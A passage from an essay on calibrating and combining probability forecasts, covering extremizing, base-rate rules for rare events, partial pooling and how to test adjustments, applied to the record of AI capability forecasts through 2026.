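The first objection is that the factor was chosen in hindsight. Sevilla replies that Neyman and Roughgarden's factor comes from a theorem, not from the Metaculus data, yet did almost exactly as well as the fitted one. This is a good answer to the first objection but not to the second, because the 899 questions combine the underconfident years with the later ones.

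Defenders of extremizing argued that a group's confidence probably changes slowly, so its last 100 questions should be a fair guide to the next few. A critic tested this by repeatedly fitting the extremizing factor to the previous 100 questions and applying it to later ones. Over the most recent 200 or so questions, this did only marginally better than leaving the average alone. This is the fairest of these tests because it uses only what a forecaster would have known at the time, and it gives little reason to extremize Metaculus forecasts made after 2020. Sevilla gave a tentative recommendation and reports that Neyman thinks the factor should ultimately come from data.

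### Methods that use more than the average

An average of 36 percent could come from ten people who all say about 36, or from nine who say 30 and one who says 90. The person who says 90 may be wrong, or may know something decisive. Powell and colleagues developed a method that learns from past questions how much to take such minorities into account.

They measure the minority's direction by skewness, which is the average cubed distance from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is positive if a few forecasts lie far above the rest. Forecasts near 0 or 100 percent are naturally lopsided, so the researchers subtract the skewness of a standard smooth curve (a beta distribution) with the same mean and variance. In the example with nine forecasts of 30 percent and one of 90, the skewness is 2.7 and the smooth curve accounts for 0.4, which leaves an excess of 2.3. The combined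 forecast is

logit(new p) = a + b × logit(average p) + c × (excess skewness)^(1/3),

with a, b and c fitted to past outcomes. A positive c moves the forecast toward the minority, and a negative c moves it away. Without the last term, the formula is ordinary Platt scaling of the average.

Powell and colleagues tested the formula on questions they had not used to fit it. On the Good Judgment Project questions, Platt scaling improved the plain average's Brier score from 0.098 to 0.061, and adding the skewness term improved it to 0.046. The skewness term also raised the share of forecasts on the right side of 50 percent from 91 to 95 percent, and the fitted slope b from 3.4 to 4.8. It seems that an average can be pushed further from 50 percent without becoming less accurate once the formula allows for an informed minority that disagrees.

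The gain was smaller on 500 general-knowledge statements, most of which Peker and Wilkening also used. The skewness term improved the Brier score on these from 0.107 to 0.098. Platt scaling had already raised the share of averages on the right side of 50 percent from about 75 to 85 percent, and the skewness term added only one more percentage point. Platt scaling's improvement must have come from its intercept, a, because multiplying log-odds never moves a forecast across 50 percent. People had been too ready to believe the statements, and the intercept lowered every average.

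The minority was usually well informed in both data sets, but it might not be elsewhere. The method also needs many forecasts. Each tournament question had about 500 forecasters, and each statement had about 100. In a group of ten, one careless answer could determine the skewness.

Peker and Wilkening's method needs no past outcomes to find the starting point, but it asks forecasters an additional question: what will the other forecasters say on average? People who have learned nothing beyond what everyone knows should expect others to agree with them on average. Those with evidence of their own should expect others to be closer to the common starting point. For example, if the starting point is 70 percent, someone who says 90 might expect an average of 80, and someone who says 50 might expect 60. The researchers fit a straight line to these answers,

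expected average = β₀ + β₁ × own forecast,

and find where the two are equal, at β₀/(1 − β₁). In the example, β₀ is 0.35 and β₁ is 0.5, which gives 70 percent. This assumes that the evidence for true statements is as strong, on average, as the evidence against false ones.

Suppose the group's average is 60 percent. With a factor of 3, extremizing away from 50 percent raises it to 77 percent. Extremizing away from the estimated starting point of 70 percent lowers it to 38 percent, because the forecasters' evidence has moved them down from 70.

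Comparing the average with the estimated starting point gave the right direction on 77 percent of the 910 tasks, while comparing it with 50 percent did so on 69 percent. All of the gain came from false statements, where the number of correct directions rose from 210 to 433 out of 473. On true statements, it fell from 416 to 270 out of 437. Probabilities from Peker and Wilkening's method were nevertheless better calibrated than averages extremized away from 50 percent, especially with factors of 3 and 3.5. Their preliminary paper shows the distribution of Brier scores but doesn't give their averages, so the size of the gain in accuracy is unclear.

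The tasks were also mostly about settled facts, where popular misconceptions are common, and nobody knows whether the method works as well for future events. On a site that displays the current average, everyone would give that number as their estimate of what others think. The method would then take it as the starting point and leave the average almost unchanged.

### Signs to look for

Someone deciding whether to extremize an average can check several things before the question resolves.

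| What to check | Favours extremizing | Favours leaving the average alone, or moving it toward the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| How people worked | Separately, without seeing other forecasts | In a team, or with the group's forecast on display |
| What they relied on | Different sources | The same few reports |
| Where their forecasts lie | All on one side of the base rate | On both sides of it |
| What the number is | A plain average or median | A market price, or an average that someone has already extremized |
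| How often recent events with an average near 70 percent happened | More than 76 percent of the time, for a factor of 1.73 | 70 percent of the time or less |

Neyman suspects that close agreement between forecasters usually means they have the same information. But people who investigated separately can also agree, so it helps to ask them what they read.

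## How much adjustment can a few past cases justify?

The last check in that table needs a record of past outcomes, which is often short. There may be too few comparable events to give a base rate, or too few resolved forecasts to show whether a forecaster is overconfident. Either shortage can occur without the other. Someone with 2,000 resolved forecasts about elections may have no base rate for a new kind of treaty, and a century of earthquake records doesn't help us judge whether a seismologist who has made ten forecasts is overconfident.

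### Base rates when almost nothing has happened

If an event hasn't happened in any of the past ten years, its observed share is 0, which Cromwell's rule forbids as a forecast. The usual repair is to add imaginary observations. Laplace's rule of succession adds one period in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. After s events in n periods, the chance of an event in the next period is

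(s + 1)/(n + 2).

The Jeffreys estimate adds half an observation of each kind, which gives

(s + 1/2)/(n + 1).

With no event in 10 periods, Laplace's rule gives 8.3 percent and the Jeffreys estimate gives 4.5 percent.

Each formula follows from a prior belief about how often the event really happens. Laplace's rule treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. The Jeffreys estimate puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100 percent, since many things almost never or almost always happen. Neither allows for an event that is simply impossible. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) discusses a rule that does. After n periods without the event, the chance of another such period is

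(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 3)/(n + 2).

If we give half of the prior probability to "it never happens" and spread the other half evenly over all rates, the chance of the event in the next period is 1/(n + 2)² after n empty periods, or 0.7 percent after ten.

| Record | Observed share | Haldane | Jeffreys | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 3 | 0 | 4.0 percent | 12.5 percent | 20 percent |
| 0 in 10 | 0 | 0.7 percent | 4.5 percent | 8.3 percent |
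| 0 in 26 | 0 | 0.1 percent | 1.9 percent | 3.6 percent |
| 0 in 100 | 0 | 0.01 percent | 0.5 percent | 1.0 percent |
| 1 in 26 | 3.8 percent | 7.1 percent | 5.6 percent | 7.1 percent |

A forecaster who wants a floor can take it from this table, as long as they state the prior. A floor of 5 percent matches the Jeffreys estimate after 9 empty periods and the Laplace estimate after 18. After 100 empty periods, it is at least five times too high under either estimate. Unlike a fixed cap, a floor taken from the data falls as the record gets longer. It applies only when the forecaster has no other evidence, and good evidence about the particular case can justify a lower number.

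Ten periods without an event are only weak evidence that the event is rare. An event with a true rate of 26 percent per period has about a 5 percent chance of not happening in ten periods in a row.

### What counts as a comparable case?

Laplace's rule gives different answers depending on how we divide up time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine a region with no earthquakes in the past decade. If we count the decade as one period, the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is 33 percent. If we count it as ten separate years, the chance is 48 percent, and as the periods get shorter it approaches 50. They recommend a formula that doesn't depend on the division. After s events in T years, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

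1 − (T/(T + t))^(s + 1).

If the record starts with the first known event because nobody knows what came before, they leave that event out of the count.

By the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved one Millennium Problem in about 26 years. The formula gives a 7 percent chance of another solution within a year, 30 percent within five years and 60 percent within fifteen. But Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula, like Laplace's rule, gives probabilities that are too high for events we would expect to take a long time, especially if the record is short.

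Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, faced this problem in a 2021 report on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. The report defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Laplace's rule gave a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036 if each year from 1956 counted as a failed attempt. Starting the count in 2000 raised this to 43 percent, and starting it in 1800 lowered it to 7 percent. The rule would have given a 91 percent chance of success within the first ten years of research, because it starts from a 50 percent chance in the first year.

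Open Philanthropy replaced that 50 percent with a figure based on comparison classes, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. If the chance in the first year is 1/N and the prior contains v imaginary successes, the chance in the next year after n failures is

1/(N + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. If the first-year chance is instead 1 in 300 and v is still 1, 64 failures lower the annual chance only from 0.33 to 0.27 percent. The choice of comparison class therefore matters far more than the 64 years of data. Open Philanthropy's central estimate was 8 percent by 2036, and other inputs it found plausible gave estimates from 1 to 18 percent. The calculation deliberately left out how capable AI systems already were, so even in 2021 it was only a starting point.

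The choice of comparison class can also reverse the direction of an adjustment. The 5 percent forecast for the Millennium Problems was about AI, which had solved none of them before 2026. If we count all 26 years, the Jeffreys estimate is 1.9 percent. If we count only three years, on the grounds that earlier AI systems had no hope of succeeding, it is 12.5 percent. Extremizing the 5 percent forecast away from the base rate raises it in the first case and lowers it in the second. When reasonable base rates fall on both sides of a forecast, there is little reason to extremize it away from any of them.

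### Twenty forecasts are not enough

Suppose someone has made 20 forecasts of 95 percent and three of the events didn't happen. The forecaster looks overconfident, because only 85 percent of the events happened. But if the outcomes are independent, a calibrated forecaster would have three or more misses about 7.5 percent of the time. A forecaster whose events happen 90 percent of the time misses twice as often as they should, but would have three or more misses only about 32 percent of the time. Waiting for three misses before making a correction would therefore usually leave this second forecaster uncorrected.

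With 150 forecasts of 95 percent, the calibrated and overconfident forecasters are easier to tell apart. The calibrated one would have about a 4 percent chance of missing 13 or more, compared with about 75 percent for the overconfident one.

The problem also affects forecasts nearer to 50 percent. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives 80 percent to the more likely outcome on each of 50 questions, and an analyst uses the results to estimate the best extremizing factor. The right factor is 1, but the standard error of the estimate is about 0.25, so chance could plausibly produce an estimate anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. With an estimate of 0.5, the analyst would adopt Ben's formula, which turns 80 percent into 67 percent.

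### Fifty questions can be worth eight

These calculations assume that each question is a separate test. Questions about AI often depend on the same thing, such as how quickly the best models improve, so one surprise can make many forecasts wrong at once. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of r, then n questions tell us as much about the average hit rate as

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 50 questions carry the information of about 8.5. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the formula never exceeds 1/r, which is 10 here. It helps much more to spread the questions out. If the 50 questions cover ten unrelated topics, with five on each and a correlation of 0.1 only within topics, they are worth about 36.

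Correlation also makes several misses more likely for a calibrated forecaster. In a standard model of correlated outcomes (the beta-binomial) with a correlation of 0.1, the calibrated forecaster's chance of missing three or more out of 20 rises from 7.5 percent to about 14 percent. The overconfident forecaster's chance barely changes, from 32 to 31 percent. Three or more misses are therefore only about twice as likely from the overconfident forecaster, down from about four times as likely without correlation.

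### Pulling a topic's adjustment toward the general one

A forecaster may have a long record overall but a short one on the topic at hand. Using the overall adjustment ignores real differences between topics, but an adjustment fitted to a handful of questions mostly reflects chance. Satopää and colleagues saw signs of this overfitting in the Good Judgment Project data. Their fitted Platt scaling added noise to long-range forecasts, most of all for untrained teams, which had the least data. They suggest restraining the fitted slope and intercept.

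Partial pooling does this by averaging the two adjustments, with more weight on the topic's own as its record grows. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, give the topic's adjustment a weight of

n/(n + 50),

where n is the number of resolved questions on the topic, and give the rest to the general adjustment. The two count equally at 50 questions.

Suppose Carla's record on all topics implies a factor of 1, but the best factor on her 20 resolved questions about AI is 1.73. The weight on 1.73 is 20/70, or 29 percent, so she should use a factor of 1.21. This turns a forecast of 80 percent into 84 percent, whereas 1.73 would turn it into 92. If the best factor is still 1.73 after 200 questions about AI, its weight is 80 percent and she should use 1.58, which turns 80 percent into 90.

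The constant of 50 reflects a judgment about how much topics differ. As in the noise model for individual forecasts, the best weight is the share of variance that is signal, but here the noise shrinks as more questions resolve. For forecasts of 80 percent, a constant of 50 is about right if the true factors for different topics have a standard deviation of 0.25. If topics differ less than that, the constant should be higher. The formula also assumes that questions are independent. If Carla's 50 questions on a topic provide only as much information as 8.5 independent ones, the weight should be 15 percent instead of 50 percent.

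Tiwari and colleagues used this weight in a system that combines forecasts from four language models with an existing forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. They tested it on 4,974 questions from nine sources. They adjusted the existing forecasts with Platt scaling, where they also pulled each source's slope and intercept toward the general ones. These adjusted forecasts had a Brier score of 0.0757. The best language model alone scored 0.0946, but the combination scored 0.0732, which is 3.35 percent better than the adjusted forecasts.

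Most of that improvement came from adding the language models. Using the same weights for every source brought the score to 0.0743, and letting the weights differ between sources, with partial pooling, accounted for the remaining 0.0011. In a separate comparison before the final calibration step, pulling the weights toward the general ones improved the score by only about 0.0002. The choice of constant also made little difference. When the researchers tried values from 10 to 200, along with changes to another setting, the best combination improved the score by 0.0001. These results suggest that partial pooling is a simple precaution against large errors on small topics, but they give no special support to the number 50.

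Tiwari and colleagues also kept back 1,173 later questions as a final test. The improvement on these was 0.0023, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.0004 to 0.0049, so the improvement could have been due to chance. The questions covered 947 separate events, and they estimate they would have needed about 1,800.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* found no statistically clear gain for its main model from either ordinary Platt scaling or a partially pooled version. It also tested shrinking forecasts toward 50 percent when repeated attempts at a question disagreed, but the amount of shrinking estimated from the data was zero.

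### Adjusting without any outcomes

The method that Satopää and colleagues used to separate noise from differences in evidence works even for a group with no resolved forecasts. *Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions* (Satopää, 2021) explains that people who correctly interpret different evidence can disagree only up to a limit, so any disagreement beyond it must be noise. The method computes a combined forecast for every way of dividing the disagreement between noise and evidence, and gives more weight to the divisions that fit the group's forecasts better.

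CRAN's *The goal of braggR*, a guide to software for the method, gives an example with five forecasts of 50, 31, 12.5, 25 and 50 percent, which average 34 percent. If the forecasters started from 50 percent, the method attributes about two thirds of their disagreement to noise but still lowers the combined forecast to 14 percent. The 95 percent range runs from 0.2 to 28 percent, so with only five forecasts the result is very uncertain.

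The adjusted forecast depends on the starting point, and a base rate is also hard to estimate from few past events. One substitute is the group's average forecast on the third day after a question opens, when people have probably seen much the same evidence. On the Good Judgment Project data, Satopää and colleagues got very similar results whether they started from this average or from 50 percent.

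In that tournament, the method improved on the Brier score of a plain average by around 20 percent, almost entirely through better calibration. With fewer than about 20 forecasters and a lot of noise, it can shrink the average toward the starting point instead of extremizing it.

### How to test an adjustment

Whoever proposes an adjustment should write down the whole rule before seeing the test outcomes, including the target, the factor and how many resolved questions it requires. Someone who runs independent tests of 20 useless rules, each with a 5 percent chance of looking good by luck, has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one that does. Tiwari and colleagues fixed the constant of 50 in advance and made no adjustment until 150 questions had resolved. They also decided beforehand to treat an improvement of less than 0.001 in the Brier score as too small to matter.

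The next step is to split the questions by time, fitting the rule for each forecast only to questions that had already resolved when the forecast was made. A random split would put related questions in both the fitting and test data, so the rule could learn from events that hadn't happened yet. Tiwari and colleagues left an eight-week gap between their main data and the final test, and made sure that no event had questions in both.

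The analyst then scores the adjusted and unadjusted forecasts on the same questions and compares the two scores on each one, because some questions are much harder than others. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, question difficulty accounted for 62 percent of the variation in scores. Questions about the same event can be correlated, so the analyst should calculate the margin of error by resampling whole events instead of individual questions.

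A rough guide to the number of independent events needed is

(2.8 × σ/Δ)²,

where Δ is the average improvement and σ is the standard deviation of the differences between scores. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level. Suppose Carla forecasts 80 percent every time and the events happen 92 percent of the time, so that her formula is almost exactly right. Extremizing improves her Brier score by 0.014 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.063, and she needs about 150 events to show it. Most adjustments have smaller effects and need far more.

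The results should include both the Brier score and the log score, since an adjustment can look harmless on one and bad on the other. Suppose a test has 200 questions, and one event forecast at 99 percent doesn't happen. Carla's formula would have changed that forecast to 99.97 percent. The change to that one forecast would worsen the average Brier score by only 0.0001 but the average log score by 0.017.

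If the test is inconclusive, the forecaster can keep the general adjustment from a larger record, or make no adjustment if there is no such record, and repeat the test when more questions have resolved.

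## What does the record of AI capability forecasts support?

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks and in mathematics, but overestimated some other kinds of progress. Where they repeatedly guess too low, the right correction is to raise all the forecasts, including those near 50 percent. Restricting forecasts to between 5 and 95 percent raises only the lowest ones, and pushing forecasts away from 50 percent lowers every forecast below 50.

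### Errors of direction and errors of confidence

Suppose events that a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance happen 33 percent of the time. The forecaster may be overconfident, in which case events given 80 percent might happen only 67 percent of the time. Or they may underestimate AI progress, in which case events given 80 percent might happen 89 percent of the time. Low forecasts alone can't distinguish overconfidence from underestimating progress, so we need some high forecasts too.

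Shrinking toward 50 percent with d = 0.5 corrects the overconfident forecaster. The one who underestimates progress needs a shift, which adds a constant to the log-odds:

logit(new p) = logit(p) + c.

Adding a constant c to the log odds of every forecast is Platt scaling with a slope of 1. If c is ln 2, or about 0.69, the odds double, so a forecast of 20 percent becomes 33 percent, 50 becomes 67, and 80 becomes 89.

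Forecasters often give a probability distribution for a quantity, such as a benchmark score. An analyst can then check the percentile at which the true value fell. If the forecaster is calibrated, the true value is equally likely to fall at any percentile. The forecasts were too low if most true values fall above the 80th percentile, and too narrow if true values cluster at both ends of the distributions. Medians alone can show whether forecasts were too high or too low, but not whether the distributions were too narrow.

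### Forecasts that resolved by 2023

The older results are mainly of historical interest because AI was far weaker then. In a 2016 survey, 352 experts forecast when AI would reach various milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that their 90 percent intervals had failed only once by the time it was written. The experts had been 90 percent sure that AI would have beaten humans at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

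Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reviewed 111 questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, 69 of which had resolved by June 2023. Overall, the true values were spread evenly over the percentiles of the forecasts, with no sign of bias. But this was because forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and these errors cancelled out. Raising every forecast would have improved the benchmark forecasts but made the others worse.

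Some of the other questions may have had little to do with AI. Prieto points out that the supercomputers in one set of questions mostly run numerical simulations, and that the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines.

The tournament also gave some evidence that the curves were too narrow. When a forecast was too optimistic, the true value was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. For a calibrated forecaster, it would be four times as likely to fall between the 10th and the 50th as below the 10th.

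An earlier set of Metaculus questions about AI included 23 that had resolved yes or no. Prieto's analysis of those 23 implies a best extremizing factor of about 2, but the 95 percent interval, from about 1 to 7, is too wide to show how much to extremize. Prieto also cites a 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

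In 2023 Metaculus analysed all its resolved AI questions, including some about laws, funding and company strategy. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the community's forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50 percent. A critic had found a score of 0.237 on a smaller set and described the community's performance as near chance. Metaculus calculated that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster giving the same probabilities would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

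Metaculus had a second forecast, which gave more weight to people with good records and then extremized the result. It did better on the yes-or-no questions, with a score of 0.182, but slightly worse on 88 questions about quantities. There it scored 0.103, compared with 0.096 for the community and 0.172 for treating every value in the range as equally likely. That score averages the Brier score over every possible threshold, so lower is better. Extremizing a forecast of a quantity narrows its curve, and according to a comment on the analysis, the community's worst AI forecasts were already too narrow. The two forecasts also weighted people differently, so extremizing may not account for all of the gain on yes-or-no questions.

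### The surprises of the 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and experts about threats to humanity, including AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. The table shows the probability that forecasters assigned to the progress AI later made.

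| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold-level performance at the IMO, reached in July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |

The institute looked up the probability of each result after seeing it, so these differ from ordinary yes-or-no forecasts. If each percentage is the chance of a result at least this good, a calibrated forecaster's percentages would average about 50 percent. The superforecasters averaged 9.7 percent and the experts 24.6 percent, and all eight numbers are below 50. This suggests that the forecasts erred in a consistent direction, but all four results depend on how quickly language models improved, so they provide less evidence than four independent tests would.

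A 5 percent floor would change only one of the eight numbers, raising 2.3 percent to 5. Doubling the odds would raise all of them, taking the superforecasters' 9.3 percent to 17 and their 20.1 percent to 33.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Both groups expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. An upward shift to forecasts about AI benchmarks therefore shouldn't be applied to forecasts about every technology.

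Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: assume no change, and continue the current trend. The group's median was much better than its members' forecasts, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Someone forecasting a benchmark should probably check where the trend leads before making any adjustment. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving numbers, so they may do worse when progress suddenly speeds up.

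### Expert and public surveys since 2024

People who expect rapid AI progress may not need the same shift. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025 (*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

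| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |

Four of the five results were higher than the median forecast, but two of those were very close to it. If the medians were unbiased and the results independent, at least four would be higher 19 percent of the time, so this is little reason to shift the group's benchmark forecasts. The only large miss was on Cybench, where many respondents thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores because such scores would suggest dangerous hacking abilities.

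The group was much further off on the effects of AI outside the laboratory. It expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but even tripling the newer figure would have given only $19.2 billion. The group also expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6 percent did.

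*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger survey, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 339 experts make forecasts every month. Many of the questions have deadlines in 2030 or 2040, so the panel can't yet have much of a record.

An early sign comes from METR, which measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long a human expert would need. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest tasks AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, up from the 1.5 hours AI could manage when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that managed 3.1 hours. AI had covered more than four fifths of the expected increase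 with over seven months left in the year.

The panel has also raised its expectations of AI's impact. On a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society, experts' average forecast for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. These revisions don't show that the earlier forecasts were wrong. A calibrated forecaster will sometimes revise upward, but shouldn't be able to predict that the next revision will also be upward. If a group keeps revising in the same direction, it is probably reacting too slowly to the evidence.

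### Forecasts about the Millennium Problems

Forecasters gave very different probabilities that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, partly because they were answering different questions.

| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 75 on Metaculus | AI solves one before July 2025 | 0.8 percent |
| January 2025 | 14 on Metaculus | AI solves one independently, with journal publication, before 2030 | 39.3 percent |
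| August to September 2025 | Median panel expert | AI solves or substantially helps solve one by 2027 | 10 percent |
| November 2025 | 230 on Metaculus | AI solves the next one to fall | 38 percent |
| June 2026 | 17 on Metaculus | AI solves one independently, with journal publication, before 2030 | 26.5 percent |
| Summer 2026 | Top human and AI forecasters | AI solves one in 2026 | 5 percent |

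The 0.8 percent comes from Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, and no AI had solved one by that July. The 38 percent comes from a question by isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*

*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, in September 2026, about 88 hours after starting. On November 20, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

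The two forecasts with journal publication come from one Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). Forecasters lowered their estimate of the chance of success before 2030 from 39.3 to 26.5 percent just months before OpenAI's result. There were so few forecasters that one or two people could have caused the change.

Spreading the 26.5 percent evenly over the three and a half years to 2030 gives about a 4 percent chance for the second half of 2026. That is close to the top forecasters' 5 percent and about twice the 2 percent that the crude base rate of 4 percent a year gives for six months. The forecasters had allowed for some acceleration, but far too little.

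LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the panel experts disagreed about how much the base rate mattered. Experts with low forecasts often stressed how rarely mathematicians had solved these problems. Those with high forecasts mostly ignored the base rate or argued that AI had changed the situation, and pointed to AI's gold-level results at the IMO. They also cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems. The problem was later identified as Navier-Stokes, which OpenAI solved 20 months after his statement.

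The experts' median probability by 2030 was 20 percent, but a quarter of them gave at least 50 percent. Extremizing would have lowered the median to 8.3 percent, further from the estimates of this better-informed minority. It would also have lowered the median for 2027 from 10 percent to 2.2 percent.

Not everyone underestimated AI in mathematics. In December 2025, *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) gave a 70 percent chance that at least four of the seven problems would be solved by 2040. Three are now solved, including the one that a mathematician solved before the AI results, so the forecast will come true if one more is solved in the next 13 years.

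The wording of a question can matter as much as AI's abilities. Some experts kept their forecasts for 2027 and 2030 low because the Millennium Prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that the prizes were still unclaimed in December 2026, and OpenAI said it wouldn't seek the one for Navier-Stokes. Several mathematicians also coordinated OpenAI's agents, though without contributing as subject experts, so people could reasonably disagree about whether the AI was "operating independently".

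It therefore helps to forecast the ability and the formalities separately:

P(resolves yes) = P(AI can do it in time) × P(the terms are met in time, if AI can do it).

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 40 percent chance of solving a problem by a deadline, and that a solution would have a 50 percent chance of meeting the formal terms, such as journal publication, in time. The combined forecast is 20 percent. If the forecaster has a record of underestimating AI, doubling the odds that AI solves the problem raises that chance to 57 percent and the combined forecast to 29 percent. Doubling the odds of the combined forecast instead would give 33 percent, because it would also raise the chance of meeting the formal terms, as if journals were getting faster.

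### Rescoring fourteen forecasts

A small set of forecasts can illustrate how each adjustment would have changed the scores. Eight come from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. In January 2026, Cotra chose ten tasks, giving AI about an 80 percent chance of being able to do each of five by the end of the year and about a 20 percent chance for each of five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives Cotra's assessment of all ten on August 13. The rescoring treats that assessment as final and omits two tasks whose status was unclear.

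The other six are group forecasts. Three are from the AI Digest survey and concern OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models' abilities were. The other three are about mathematics.

| Event | Forecast | Happened? |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold level at the IMO by July 2025 | 2.3 percent | Yes |
| AI solves a Millennium Problem before July 2025 | 0.8 percent | No |
| AI solves a Millennium Problem in 2026 | 5 percent | Yes |
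| OpenAI's cybersecurity rating rises to medium in 2025 | 60 percent | Yes |
| OpenAI's rating for biological and similar weapons rises to high in 2025 | 30 percent | Yes |
| OpenAI's rating for model autonomy rises to medium in 2025 | 65 percent | Yes |
| Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | 80 percent | Yes |
| Make a simple two-hour story game | 80 percent | Probably |
| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 IMO | 80 percent | Yes |
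| Make a coherent four-minute video with a plot | 80 percent | Not yet |
| Match a top player's results in the game Slay the Spire 2 | 20 percent | Not yet |
| Organize a wedding for 100 guests | 20 percent | Not yet |
| Make a short film good enough for festivals | 20 percent | Not yet |
| Make an excellent ten-hour text game | 20 percent | Not yet |

The next table gives the average scores, with the extremizing factor of 1.73 and, for comparison, a shift that doubles the odds.

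| Adjustment | Brier, six group forecasts | Brier, Cotra's eight | Brier, all | Log score, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.438 | 0.115 | 0.254 | 0.86 |
| Cap at 5 and 95 percent | 0.430 | 0.115 | 0.250 | 0.81 |
| Extremizing away from 50 percent | 0.470 | 0.111 | 0.265 | 1.22 |
| Doubling the odds | 0.355 | 0.159 | 0.243 | 0.78 |

The cap barely improved the Brier score because it changed only two forecasts. Extremizing did worst overall because it lowered the two mathematics forecasts that were already far too low. Doubling the odds helped the groups, who had underestimated AI, but made Cotra's forecasts worse because AI had not yet done any of the harder tasks.

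These results depend heavily on the choice of events. Without the 2.3 and 5 percent forecasts, all four Brier scores would be between 0.139 and 0.144. The IMO forecast is also an unfair choice because its deadline is the month when AI succeeded. Surprising successes also attract more attention than failures such as the one on the Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which resolved no.

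The apparent benefit of extremizing Cotra's forecasts is just as fragile, because it depends on how two unclear tasks are scored. Cotra gave an 80 percent chance to AI organizing a children's party and a 20 percent chance to AI writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference. Cotra felt that AI had met the second "in spirit", though critics doubted it could explain its results well enough. If we count the party as a failure and the paper as a success, extremizing worsens the Brier score for the ten forecasts from 0.220 to 0.257. Fourteen forecasts can illustrate the adjustments, but they can't show which is best, especially since many of them depend on the same advances in AI.

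### Why a date forecast needs more than a floor

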